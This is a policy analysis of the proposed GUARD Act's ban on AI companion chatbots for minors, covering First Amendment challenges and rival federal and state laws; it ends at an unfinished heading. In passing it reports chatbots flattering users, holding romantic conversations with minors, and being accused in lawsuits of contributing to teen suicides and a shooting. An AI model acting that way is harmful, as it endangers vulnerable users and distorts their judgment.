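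Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the hearing that puberty makes the brain unusually sensitive to social feedback before teenagers have developed the self-control to stop seeking it. A chatbot that nearly always agrees gives them plenty of feedback but no practice with the minor conflicts that he said they need to learn empathy and compromise. NCOSE argues that companies benefit commercially when a companion replaces a child's friends and family, because engagement increases.

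Prinstein also said that teenagers who fail to learn these skills face lifelong problems with mental and physical health. That may well be true, but in his spoken testimony he didn't describe any study measuring whether companions keep teenagers from learning them. The experiments by Kirk's and Kim's teams support earlier steps in the argument, that attachment grows and that troubled adolescents are the most attracted to chatbots that invite it, but the claim that attachment leads to lasting harm is still mostly inference.

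Supporters also distrust filters because companies choose how strict to make them. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (2025) recounts how Reuters found that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. Hawley compares such conversations to grooming and told Fox News that a human who did the same would be in jail.

ITIF replies that one-sided attachments are a normal part of growing up. Children bond with Elmo from *Sesame Street*, and imagined relationships with characters and celebrities can give adolescents a safe way to explore who they are. A supporter of the ban could answer that a chatbot, unlike Elmo, can remember a child's secrets and ask her to stay longer. ITIF partly accepts the difference, saying it is unclear whether chatbots will make it harder for children to tell fantasy from reality.

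ITIF also objects to comparisons with addictive products. At the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin recalled his fight against tobacco companies. ITIF answers that tobacco harms every child who uses it, whatever the brand, while chatbots differ from one another and research shows no health damage on a similar scale. This is a fair criticism of the comparison but a weaker argument against caution, because scientists have studied cigarettes for decades and companions for only a few years.

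ITIF cites a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues showing that people prefer chatbots that affirm them, even when the advice is bad. ITIF concludes that lawmakers shouldn't take this away. The same study also found that a single flattering exchange made people less willing to repair a quarrel and more certain that they were right. The participants were not schoolchildren, but the effect is close to the harm that Prinstein fears.

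A commentary in The Fulcrum agrees that attachment is the danger but opposes the ban, because banning companions would still leave teenagers with general-purpose assistants that also act like people. It proposes that chatbots sound like machines by default when talking to anyone under 18. The two approaches overlap, because a company that adopted this default would have a good argument that the GUARD Act's ban doesn't apply to the version it offers minors.

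### Maturity, benefits and parents

The first of ITIF's three arguments against the ban is that a single rule for all minors is too crude, because 13-year-olds differ greatly from 16-year-olds, and 16-year-olds from one another. ITIF says elsewhere that the ability to understand long-term consequences generally isn't complete until about 15 or 16, which is a better argument for a lower age limit than for no limit. Supporters of the ban can point out that Adam Raine was 16 and the teenager in the Lacey case was 17, although both used ChatGPT.

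ITIF also argues that a ban would take away support that lonely teenagers can use at any hour, when they may have nobody to talk to and professional help is scarce. It says most young people treat companions as tools and don't mistake them for friends. Common Sense Media's survey partly supports this. In it, 46% of respondents saw companions mainly as tools or programs, and 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with companions. Yet 31% of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends.

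The benefits are easiest to defend for chatbots that handle a crisis well, and in Brewster's tests those were mostly general-purpose assistants. If the ban doesn't cover such assistants, a teenager who loses Character.AI can still ask ChatGPT for advice. ITIF's objection is much stronger if the ban covers ChatGPT too, but the possible gain in safety is also larger, since most pending suits involving minors concern general-purpose assistants.

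Finally, ITIF wants parents to decide, with controls they can adjust to their child. Hawley responds by citing Jane Doe, who had set screen-time limits, used parental controls and kept her son off social media. At the hearing he told her that she had used "every parental control tool available" and that her son had still been harmed. Her experience shows that those controls failed in 2023, but not that controls inside the chatbot, such as switching off memory or romantic characters, would fail too.

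Parents can use such controls only if they know about the chatbot, and Torney testified that 37% of parents knew their children were using AI. ITIF itself warns that giving parents full records of conversations could endanger teenagers whose parents don't have their best interests at heart. It also notes that children can get around time limits by opening extra accounts or borrowing a friend's. Teenagers could try the same to get around a ban, although the GUARD Act would require the company to check the age of whoever opened the extra account.

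## Whether the ban would survive a First Amendment challenge

The First Amendment forbids Congress from passing laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and technology companies would almost certainly invoke it against the GUARD Act before its duties began. NetChoice has already sued many states over age limits on social media. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reported two more suits in November 2026.

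A court would first decide whether the ban restricts protected speech. If it does, the court would ask whether the ban depends on the content of that speech, because the answer largely determines how much the government has to prove to justify the ban. The court could also strike down the ban as too vague, even if Congress had a good enough reason for it.

### Is talking to a chatbot protected speech?

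The First Amendment question is easier for the user's own words. A girl who types out how she feels about a breakup is expressing herself, even if no person reads it. Thayer (2026) defends age checks in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, and argues that a chatbot is no more a public square than a child's diary is. Even if he is right, a law against keeping a diary would plainly restrict speech.

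The best-known ruling on a chatbot's replies came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that users have a First Amendment right to receive what its characters write. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men it was not allowed to serve. But Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage of the case.

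The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway thought the company had asserted this likeness without explaining it. She also relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social networks select posts. Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves that selection to a language model.

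*Garcia* is weak authority for the GUARD Act's defenders. Other courts don't have to follow a district judge's ruling, Conway expressly left open whether chatbot output is speech, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review her decision. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman calls her doubt clearly wrong because speech is stringing words together, though he accepts that a court could ask who the speaker is. He also points to *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois case in which the court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, reasoning that expression doesn't lose protection by being engaging.

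Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that courts had not definitively answered that question by July 2026. A widow has since contested OpenAI's First Amendment argument in a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

The better argument for protecting chatbot output rests on the reader's rights. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipient's rights, so it may not matter that a chatbot has no rights of its own.

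Barthold's second argument is that companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits. Barrett's question is a bigger problem for this argument than for the first, because the bill covers only chatbots whose replies their makers have not fully determined. But a court needs to accept only one of the two arguments, and most courts probably would.

### How much would the government have to prove?

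Courts use three standards, which they call levels of scrutiny:

| Level | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts protected speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way of serving it that would work as well |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law affects speech but is neutral about content, or requires age checks for material that is obscene for minors | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary |
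| Rational basis | The law doesn't restrict protected speech | A legitimate interest and a reasonable connection to it |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, often survive intermediate scrutiny, and almost always survive rational-basis review, so the parties would spend much of the lawsuit arguing over which level applies.

A law is content-based if it singles out speech for its topic or message. Barthold argues that companion bans do this because they keep minors from conversation that legislators consider too intimate or persuasive. ITIF also says that the GUARD Act is content-based, and predicts that it will fail in court for that reason.

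The definition of an AI companion gives challengers good evidence that the ban depends on the content of speech. To apply the affection criterion, a court must read the chatbot's replies and decide whether they suggest attachment to the user. "I missed you today" counts toward the ban, unlike "Your essay is due today." The criterion on emotional disclosures depends on what the user has chosen to talk about. The persona criterion is less clearly tied to content, since a character can keep the same name while discussing anything.

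The committee's amendment may have made this problem worse. Thayer advises legislators to keep chatbot laws content-neutral, and expects intermediate scrutiny for rules that cover every chatbot. The committee limited the age checks to companion chatbots, a category that a court can't identify without reading the conversation.

### Does the bill regulate a product or ideas?

Supporters' best answer is that the ban concerns how a product behaves. It applies to chatbots that simulate a relationship, whether they discuss religion, politics or chemistry, and it prohibits no opinion. Thayer compares chatbots to swimming pools. Landowners fence their pools because, under the old doctrine of "attractive nuisance", they can be liable for leaving something on their property that is likely to entice and injure a child.

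*Garcia* gives this argument some support. Conway let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not the ideas expressed in it. Goldman thinks this distinction fails because nobody can describe the supposed defects without describing what the app does, which is produce words.

Courts have split over similar arguments about social media laws. Florida bars children under 14 from accounts on networks with features such as endless scrolling. In November 2025, a federal appeals court treated that law as content-neutral and let the state enforce it while the case continued. The next month, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against algorithms and design features that could cause users to kill themselves, buy drugs or develop eating disorders. Although that law also targeted design, the judge found that its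 provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech", according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*.

The GUARD Act falls between these two laws. A chatbot's lasting memory is a feature like endless scrolling, which works the same way whatever the posts are about, but an expression of affection is a message. The Supreme Court held in *Boos v. Barry* (1988) that the emotional effect of speech on its audience is not a content-neutral reason to restrict it, which weakens any argument by supporters that they object to the attachment it creates and not to the message. The product argument would be much stronger for a bill that limited memory or unprompted messages and didn't mention affection.

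### Violent games and pornography

One of the two Supreme Court decisions that would matter most in the case is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion treated games as protected speech and applied strict scrutiny. Governments may keep children from a few traditional categories of material, such as sexual material that is obscene for minors, but they can't add violence to those categories just because they consider it harmful.

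California's evidence was also too weak. Its studies found correlations between violent games and aggression, but didn't show that the games caused the aggression, and the effects were small. The law was too narrow to achieve its purpose, because it didn't cover violent cartoons and let any parent buy the games for a child. It was also too broad, because it restricted children whose parents had no objection.

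*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Minors have no right to such material. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state's power to keep them away from it includes the power to require proof of age. He concluded that the law burdened adults only incidentally and therefore had to satisfy only intermediate scrutiny.

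Barthold and Thayer disagree about how far *Paxton* reaches. Barthold thinks it changes the rules only for sexual material that is obscene for minors. Thayer reads it more broadly, because Thomas wrote that a general power includes the ordinary means of exercising it, and mentioned age checks for alcohol, tobacco and tattoos. But those examples concern how to enforce an age limit that is already valid. *Brown* held that minors have a First Amendment right to violent video games, and they have no such right to buy beer.

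Some companions resemble the websites in *Paxton*. If Grok's Ani describes sex to a 15-year-old, Congress can probably require an age check, at least for that part of the service. Captain Mira, which remembers a boy's chemistry test and takes him on adventures, is much closer to a video game. Much of what the ban would keep from minors is friendly, romantic or consoling speech that isn't sexual, and no traditional exception to the First Amendment covers it.

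A court could still decide that a companion is too different from a game for *Brown* to control. The majority saw nothing new in interactivity, since readers had long been able to choose how some stories ended. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, warned against assuming that new technology is just like the old. Unlike the games of 2011, a companion can listen to a child's secrets and bring them up the next day. But the challenge to the GUARD Act is stronger than the challenge to California's law in one respect. California let parents buy violent games for their children, while the GUARD Act gives parents no way to allow a companion they approve of.

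That difference also weakens an argument Thayer takes from Thomas's dissent in *Brown*. Thomas wrote that the founding generation gave parents authority over what their children read and heard, so the freedom of speech didn't include a right to bypass them. His view would support a law requiring parents' consent, but it gives much less support to a ban that applies even when parents would consent.

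### Applying strict scrutiny to the bill

The fifth finding in the U.S. Senate's reported text of the bill declares that protecting children from AI companions that simulate human interaction "without accountability" is a compelling governmental interest. That declaration doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted that protecting minors' physical and psychological well-being is a compelling interest, but still struck down a ban on indecent telephone messages because Congress had not adequately shown that narrower measures would fail.

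The government would therefore probably persuade a court that its goal is important enough, but have more trouble showing the link between that goal and the ban. Under *Brown*, uncertainty in the evidence counts against the government. Preventing suicide and sexual exploitation is a strong reason to act, but no study has yet shown that ordinary companion use causes lasting harm to minors. The findings cite no research, and the committee published no report that might have supplied any. The government would have to rely on testimony from the September 2025 hearing and on experts at trial.

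The ban is easier to defend if its definition is read to exclude general-purpose assistants. Minors would then keep access to ChatGPT despite the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, and a challenger would argue that a law with such a gap can't be essential to protecting children. But legislators don't have to solve a whole problem at once, so the gap alone wouldn't invalidate the ban. Reading the definition to include assistants would close the gap, but the ban would then block a large amount of harmless and useful speech.

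Challengers would also propose less restrictive measures, and under *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) the government has to prove that a plausible alternative would be ineffective. They could suggest:

- parental controls over memory, romantic characters and time spent;
- an age check that appears only when a conversation turns sexual, which Barthold favors;
- a required referral to a crisis line, without ending the conversation;
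- the GUARD Act's own criminal provisions.

The government may have the most trouble explaining why it needs to ban all companion chatbot conversations with minors instead of only punishing companies for the worst ones. Its best answer is that criminal penalties for those conversations don't address emotional dependence. The government could cite Jane Doe's testimony to argue that parental controls aren't enough either.

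Congress could require parental consent instead, but that might also be unconstitutional. Scalia wrote in *Brown* that a consent requirement puts the government's authority behind a restriction "subject only to a parental veto", and he doubted that states could impose one. A consent requirement would still be less restrictive than a ban with no exceptions, which is the comparison a court would make.

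Adults have a separate objection to the age check. In *Paxton*, they had no right to avoid one because the state could lawfully keep minors away from the material. If minors have a right to talk to Captain Mira, that reasoning no longer applies, and every adult user would have to identify themselves to enforce an unlawful ban. Thayer considers the loss of anonymity minor because anonymity mainly protects people from retaliation by other people, and a chatbot can't ostracize anyone. But the company keeps a record of the conversation, and a breach could expose it. EFF adds that dissidents, undocumented people and survivors of abuse often avoid any service that demands identification.

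Under intermediate scrutiny, the ban would have a reasonable chance of surviving. The government wouldn't have to use the least restrictive method, and age checks that work fairly well would help its case. It would still have to justify barring a 17-year-old, even with parental approval, from using a companion that never discusses sex or self-harm.

### Is the definition too vague?

Even a law with a good purpose is invalid if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits or if it lets officials enforce it as they like. Judges tolerate less vagueness in laws that affect speech, because a company unsure of what is prohibited will also avoid speech that is legal. They tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil rather than criminal, which helps the ban because violating it is not a crime.

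EFF called the definitions in the original bill imprecise and unconstitutionally overbroad. The committee has since rewritten the companion definition, but "social entity", "emotional interaction" and the scope of "sustained" are open to serious dispute. A company could show a judge the breakup conversation with the 16-year-old and ask whether it makes the assistant a companion. If the government's lawyers couldn't answer, that would be strong evidence of vagueness.

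Hard cases don't make a whole law vague, however. Replika's maker could hardly claim to be unsure whether it offers a companion. Judges also try to interpret a statute in a way that avoids constitutional problems if the wording allows it. That gives them another reason to read "sustained" as applying to emotional interactions, which would keep most general-purpose assistants outside the ban. A court could therefore protect ChatGPT without striking down any part of the law. Under the same interpretation, Character.AI would lose the vagueness argument and have only its free speech argument left.

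### What courts have done with state laws

No court appears to have ruled on whether a state's companion chatbot law violates the First Amendment. More than ten states have chatbot laws, but most do not take effect before 2027, according to Legis1, a legislative news site. The closest pending case may be xAI's July 2026 suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which alters pictures to make people appear nude. Masnick and Gellis (2026), who write for the technology site Techdirt, dislike such apps but consider the ban far too broad.

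Rulings on other age limits are a better guide, although most are preliminary injunctions, which block a law while the case continues because the challenger seems likely to win. An appeals court can reverse them.

In December 2025, Judge Robert Pitman blocked a Texas law that would have required age checks before people could download apps. He found it likely to be an unconstitutional content-based restriction (JURIST, *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law*, 2025). In February 2026, another federal judge blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors on social media (DLA Piper, *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked*, 2026). The judge found that the law's age checks burdened the rights of adults as well as minors (Mealey's, *Judge*, 2026). Both laws reached far more people than the GUARD Act's age checks would if "companion" is read narrowly.

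Other courts have been more willing to let states act. In August 2025, the Supreme Court allowed Mississippi to enforce age checks and parental consent for social media while the litigation continued (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). The Court gave no reasons, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a dispute over its social media law for minors. Masnick and Gellis see that decision as a sign that courts are extending *Paxton* beyond pornography. Two months later, a federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law that keeps personalized feeds from children unless a parent consents, according to Masnick (2026).

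These decisions make the ban more likely to survive than it seemed before *Paxton*. But the Mississippi, Ohio and California laws all let parents consent. Florida's outright ban covers only children under 14, while the GUARD Act's covers everyone under 18 and has no exceptions. As applied to nonsexual companions, the ban is still more likely to fail than survive, mainly because *Brown* remains the law and the Act's definition of a companion depends on what a chatbot says to its user.

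### What the severability clause would save

A ruling against only the ban in section 6 would not restore minors' access, because the account rules in section 5 would still admit only verified adults. Opponents would have to challenge both sections, and a court that found the ban unconstitutional would probably reject the age checks for the same reason.

The severability clause covers applications of the law as well as its provisions, so a court could in principle keep the ban for sexually explicit companions and strike it down for the rest. But in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to narrow an internet indecency law this way, despite its severability clause, because the text offered no clear line to follow. The Court kept only the ban on obscene messages, because the statute listed "obscene" separately. The GUARD Act's companion definition has no separate wording for sexual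 companions. A judge could more easily rule on one product at a time, and *Moody* encourages this by requiring anyone who challenges a whole law to account for the full range of its applications.

The notices have a better chance of surviving. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Thayer thinks a notice that a chatbot is an AI would qualify. Barthold would apply strict scrutiny outside advertising and commercial transactions, but concedes that the notice is factual. He objects mainly to repeating it, and the committee has removed the half-hourly reminders.

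The notice about professional services is at greater risk because it would be false for some therapy chatbots, and its line telling users to consult a professional is advice rather than fact. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social networks tell minors how social media affects their health, finding that it would probably fail strict scrutiny (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025)). Unlike the GUARD Act's notices, however, Colorado's messages made disputed scientific claims.

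The crime covering suicide and violence is easier to defend than the sexual offense. Even Barthold is open to the idea that a state can stop a chatbot from trying to persuade a minor to commit suicide. The sexual offense resembles the law in *Paxton*, but it lacks the exception that the legal test for obscenity requires for material with serious literary or educational value for minors. A chatbot that helped a 17-year-old analyze an erotic passage in a novel might fall under its wording, so a court would have to narrow the offense or strike down part of it.

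## Other bills, state laws and the ban's chances of passing

Courts will face these constitutional questions only if Congress passes the GUARD Act, and neither chamber had voted on it by 5 December 2026. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Rival bills in Congress and new laws in California and New York mostly let minors keep using chatbots but restrict what the chatbots may do or give parents more control.

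### Bills that rely on parents

The CHATBOT Act, from Senator Cruz and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, is built around family accounts that parents control. A parent could let a 15-year-old keep talking to an AI companion, which the GUARD Act would prohibit even with the parent's approval.

Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) on 23 June 2026. Curtis is worried about children relying on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The GUARD Act responds to the same concern, but Curtis describes his bill as a framework for child safety, privacy and "parental empowerment", which suggests a different remedy.

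Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed the CHAT Act in 2025. It would have required companies to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot. In July 2026, Husted and Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a successor, the CHAT Act 2.0 (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 30 July 2026).

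### How the CHAT Act 2.0 would treat minors

The text that Husted and Kim wrote for the U.S. Senate covers tutoring chatbots and chatbots whose primary purpose is to simulate companionship or therapy. It sorts them into tiers:

- Tier I covers tutors that can't offer companionship or create "a strong parasocial attachment", meaning a one-sided emotional bond. They must remind minors at least every three hours that they are not human.
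- Tier II covers chatbots for friendship and companionship. Minors may use them, but the chatbot may not remember earlier conversations with a minor. It must give an hourly notice and suggest a break every 90 minutes.
- Tier III covers chatbots for therapy. A minor may use one only under the supervision of a licensed medical or mental health professional.

Every minor's account would need a parent's contact details and controls that let the parent monitor and limit use. If a child using a tier II or III chatbot expressed suicidal thoughts, the company would have to tell a parent without unreasonable delay. Companies would also have to take reasonable measures to prevent emotional dependency and simulated romance.

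The Captain Mira chatbot could therefore remain available to a 15-year-old, but it would not remember their previous conversations. The sponsors evidently consider memory one of the main causes of attachment.

The rule for therapy chatbots bars any teenager who downloads one alone from using it. The GUARD Act is stricter in one respect, because it has no exception for professional supervision. If Wysa's replies came from a language model and a court considered Wysa a companion, a 16-year-old could not use the public app even with her therapist's help.

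The weakest part of the CHAT Act 2.0 is its age check. A company must ask new users for their age and birth date, but the bill doesn't require proof. A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 would get the adult version, with memory and none of the parental controls. The GUARD Act would require proof of age from every user, including adults.

The "primary purpose" test also leaves out most general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT is designed for many tasks, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered Adam Raine's conversations with it. This is a large gap, since few people who turn to AI for emotional support use chatbots marketed for companionship.

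The tiers also have a gap. Professor Owl, the tutor that says it is proud of a ten-year-old, can create an attachment, which rules out tier I, but it exists mainly to teach, so it may not be in tier II either. If it is in neither tier, it wouldn't have to give the repeated notices required of a less affectionate tutor, although the general rules on accounts, parental controls and emotional dependency would still apply.

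### The House's KIDS Act

On 29 June 2026, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. The House used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and the bill received eleven more than it needed. Most of the bill concerns other online services, but it would also require parental controls for AI chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

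The KIDS Act doesn't bar minors from using companion chatbots or expressly require age verification. Joe Mullin of EFF argues that it could still lead to age checks, because companies would have duties toward users they know are minors and would want to find out which users those are to limit their legal risk. He expects many companies to use driver's licenses, passports, facial scans or software that estimates age from a user's activity.

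House negotiators changed the bill to let states keep stricter laws. Representative Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who negotiated the compromise, called it "a floor, not the ceiling". Several senators still oppose the bill, including Blumenthal, the GUARD Act's lead Democratic sponsor. They prefer the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a legal duty to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression.

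The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee advanced four child-safety proposals that day, including this bill, to address addictive design features and AI chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Some senators called the House package "toothless".

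These votes make the GUARD Act harder to pass, even though none was a vote against it. Child-safety bills from two committees now compete for the Senate's time, and the House has already passed its own legislation on chatbots. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose leaders negotiated the KIDS Act, is also one of the two committees holding the House version of the GUARD Act.

### California's test of what a chatbot can do

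PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states as acting where Congress had not. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 of 2025, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship across several interactions.

SB 243 defines companion chatbots by what they can do, while the GUARD Act defines them by how they behave. An assistant that could befriend a user might therefore fall under SB 243 even if it rarely did so. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill, concludes that ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots. It notes that many general-purpose systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly flattering.

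SB 243 also has exemptions that the GUARD Act lacks, including ones for customer service, video-game characters and standalone voice-activated devices. Alexa+ on a kitchen speaker might therefore be exempt in California but count as a companion under the broad reading of the GUARD Act.

California's SB 243 can define companion chatbots broadly because it doesn't bar anyone from using them. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user of this and suggest a break every three hours, and take measures against sexual content. Disputed words matter much more in the GUARD Act, because its definition can bar teenagers from using a product at all.

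California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The law sets time limits for minors, requires chatbot makers to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could make companies liable for failing to act (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies must also assess risks to children and submit to independent audits.

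The version before the Assembly committee in July limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day. It required conversations to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them, and it let parents switch off access for children under 16. Minors could still use companions within these limits.

California came closer to a ban in 2025 with AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Because no company can fully control what a language model writes, many would probably have had to exclude minors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and promised to work on another.

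### New York's list of forbidden features

New York's legislature passed its bill before adjourning in the first week of June, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and provides "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT clearly fits. The law then forbids twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18. Besides sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, they include:

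- suggesting that the chatbot is a human or living character, real or fictional, or feels human emotions;
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- presenting personal opinions or emotional appeals;
- flattering the user;
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions;
- using health or other personal information that is more than twelve hours old or comes from an earlier session.

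LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, describes the New York law as "banning companion chatbots for children" that engage in the prohibited categories. A company can therefore keep its young users if it removes those features, though most products sold as companions would then offer very little companionship. It isn't clear that any state has gone as far as the GUARD Act, which would ban compan
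ion chatbots for minors altogether.

The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but not knowing a user's age isn't enough for a company to offer the forbidden features. It must also have used an approved method to establish that the user is not a covered minor. A 50-year-old who wants ChatGPT to remember a health problem from last week would therefore need to pass some kind of age check, which the GUARD Act would not require on the narrow reading.

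In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, finds several of New York's categories of prohibited behavior broad or undefined. She asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The GUARD Act's phrase "emotional interaction" raises a similar question about whole products, whereas a company in New York could break the law with one misjudged reply.

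### Gatsby in a New York classroom

Khanmigo's simulated Jay Gatsby shows how differently the two laws work. The GUARD Act, read narrowly, allows a student to interview him once for an English assignment. Even on the broad reading, an interview only about the novel is a poor example of emotional interaction.

New York's law applies even without a relationship. Gatsby is a fictional human, and the chatbot writes as if it were him, so the first item on the list appears to forbid the chatbot for a 16-year-old. The law has no exemption for schools. Khan Academy could keep the exercise by having the tutor explain what Gatsby might say without pretending to be him.

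In the breakup conversation, the assistant could, in New York, tell the girl that the breakup sounds painful and suggest calling a friend. Asking whether she wanted to talk about it would be riskier, because that may go beyond a direct response to her message. The assistant could not bring up the boyfriend in a new session the next evening. On the narrow reading, the GUARD Act would prohibit none of this.

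The table assumes that each company knows the user is a teenager. California's entries use the time limits in the July version of SB 1119.

| Case | GUARD Act, narrow reading | CHAT Act 2.0 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain Mira | Closed to minors | Open, without memory | Open for up to two hours a day | Adventure may continue, but not with a human character |
| ChatGPT and the breakup | Probably open | Probably not covered | Open for up to two hours a day | Open, without personal memory or unprompted questions about feelings |
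| Khanmigo's Gatsby | Probably open | Open, with notices | Open | Gatsby himself probably forbidden |

### State laws "at least as protective"

The GUARD Act would leave in force any state law that is "at least as protective" as the Act, but it provides no method for comparing the two. New York's law is stricter than the Act on general-purpose assistants and more lenient on companion chatbots, which it lets minors use in a reduced form. A court that compared the two laws as a whole would have no obvious way to decide which protects users more.

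It is better to compare the GUARD Act with state law provision by provision. New York's limits on ChatGPT would then survive, because the Act does less to restrict what assistants say to minors. New York's rules for companion chatbots would have little effect on minors, because the Act would bar them from using those products.

The GUARD Act wouldn't automatically override even a weaker state rule. The clause protects some state laws without expressly canceling the others, and courts usually set a state law aside only if a company can't obey both laws or the state law obstructs the federal one. A company could obey both by barring minors from its companion chatbots everywhere and removing the features New York forbids from its assistant there.

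New York's rules for age checks are also compatible with the GUARD Act's. New York requires a choice of methods, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. A company could meet both sets of rules by offering a strong face scan alongside a document check. New York also requires companies to delete age data immediately unless another law requires them to keep it. That exception would cover data the GUARD Act required a company to keep, but not a driver's license saved as a precaution.

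The clause matters most for enforcement, because if it preserved these state laws, companies would face claims that the GUARD Act alone would not allow. New York's attorney general could get only an injunction under the GUARD Act, but can seek up to $25,000 per violation under the state's law, as well as damages and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation recover at least $1,000 for each one.

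ITIF counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026 and warned that differing state laws would complicate compliance. The GUARD Act would set the same minimum rule for AI companions in every state, but companies would still have to track the differences between state laws on everything else.

### The fight over exemptions

Google has been helping to write state chatbot safety laws while pushing for loopholes, McQue reported for NPR in September. An exemption can be more valuable to a company than a weaker rule because the law then doesn't cover the product at all.

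New York's law exempts chatbots offered solely for customer service, research or technical assistance, but only if they are "unable to respond" on other topics. Without that condition, a company could describe a general-purpose assistant as a research tool and claim the exemption. The CHAT Act 2.0 also exempts productivity and research chatbots, but only those programmed for a "highly specialized and narrow task".

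Companies support some proposed laws. OpenAI backed SB 1119, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators made its duties less burdensome. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots, but they dropped it after child-safety advocates and other groups objected.

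OpenAI has an obvious interest in the kind of law it supported, because California's approach lets ChatGPT keep its teenage users, whereas the broad reading of the GUARD Act would exclude them. If the GUARD Act advances, the definition of an AI companion is the obvious part for chatbot makers to lobby to change. One sentence exempting general-purpose assistants would protect ChatGPT, Gemini and possibly My AI, and the ban would still affect Replika in the same way. The exemption would also end the dispute over "sustained" for the products where it matters most.

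### What can still happen before January

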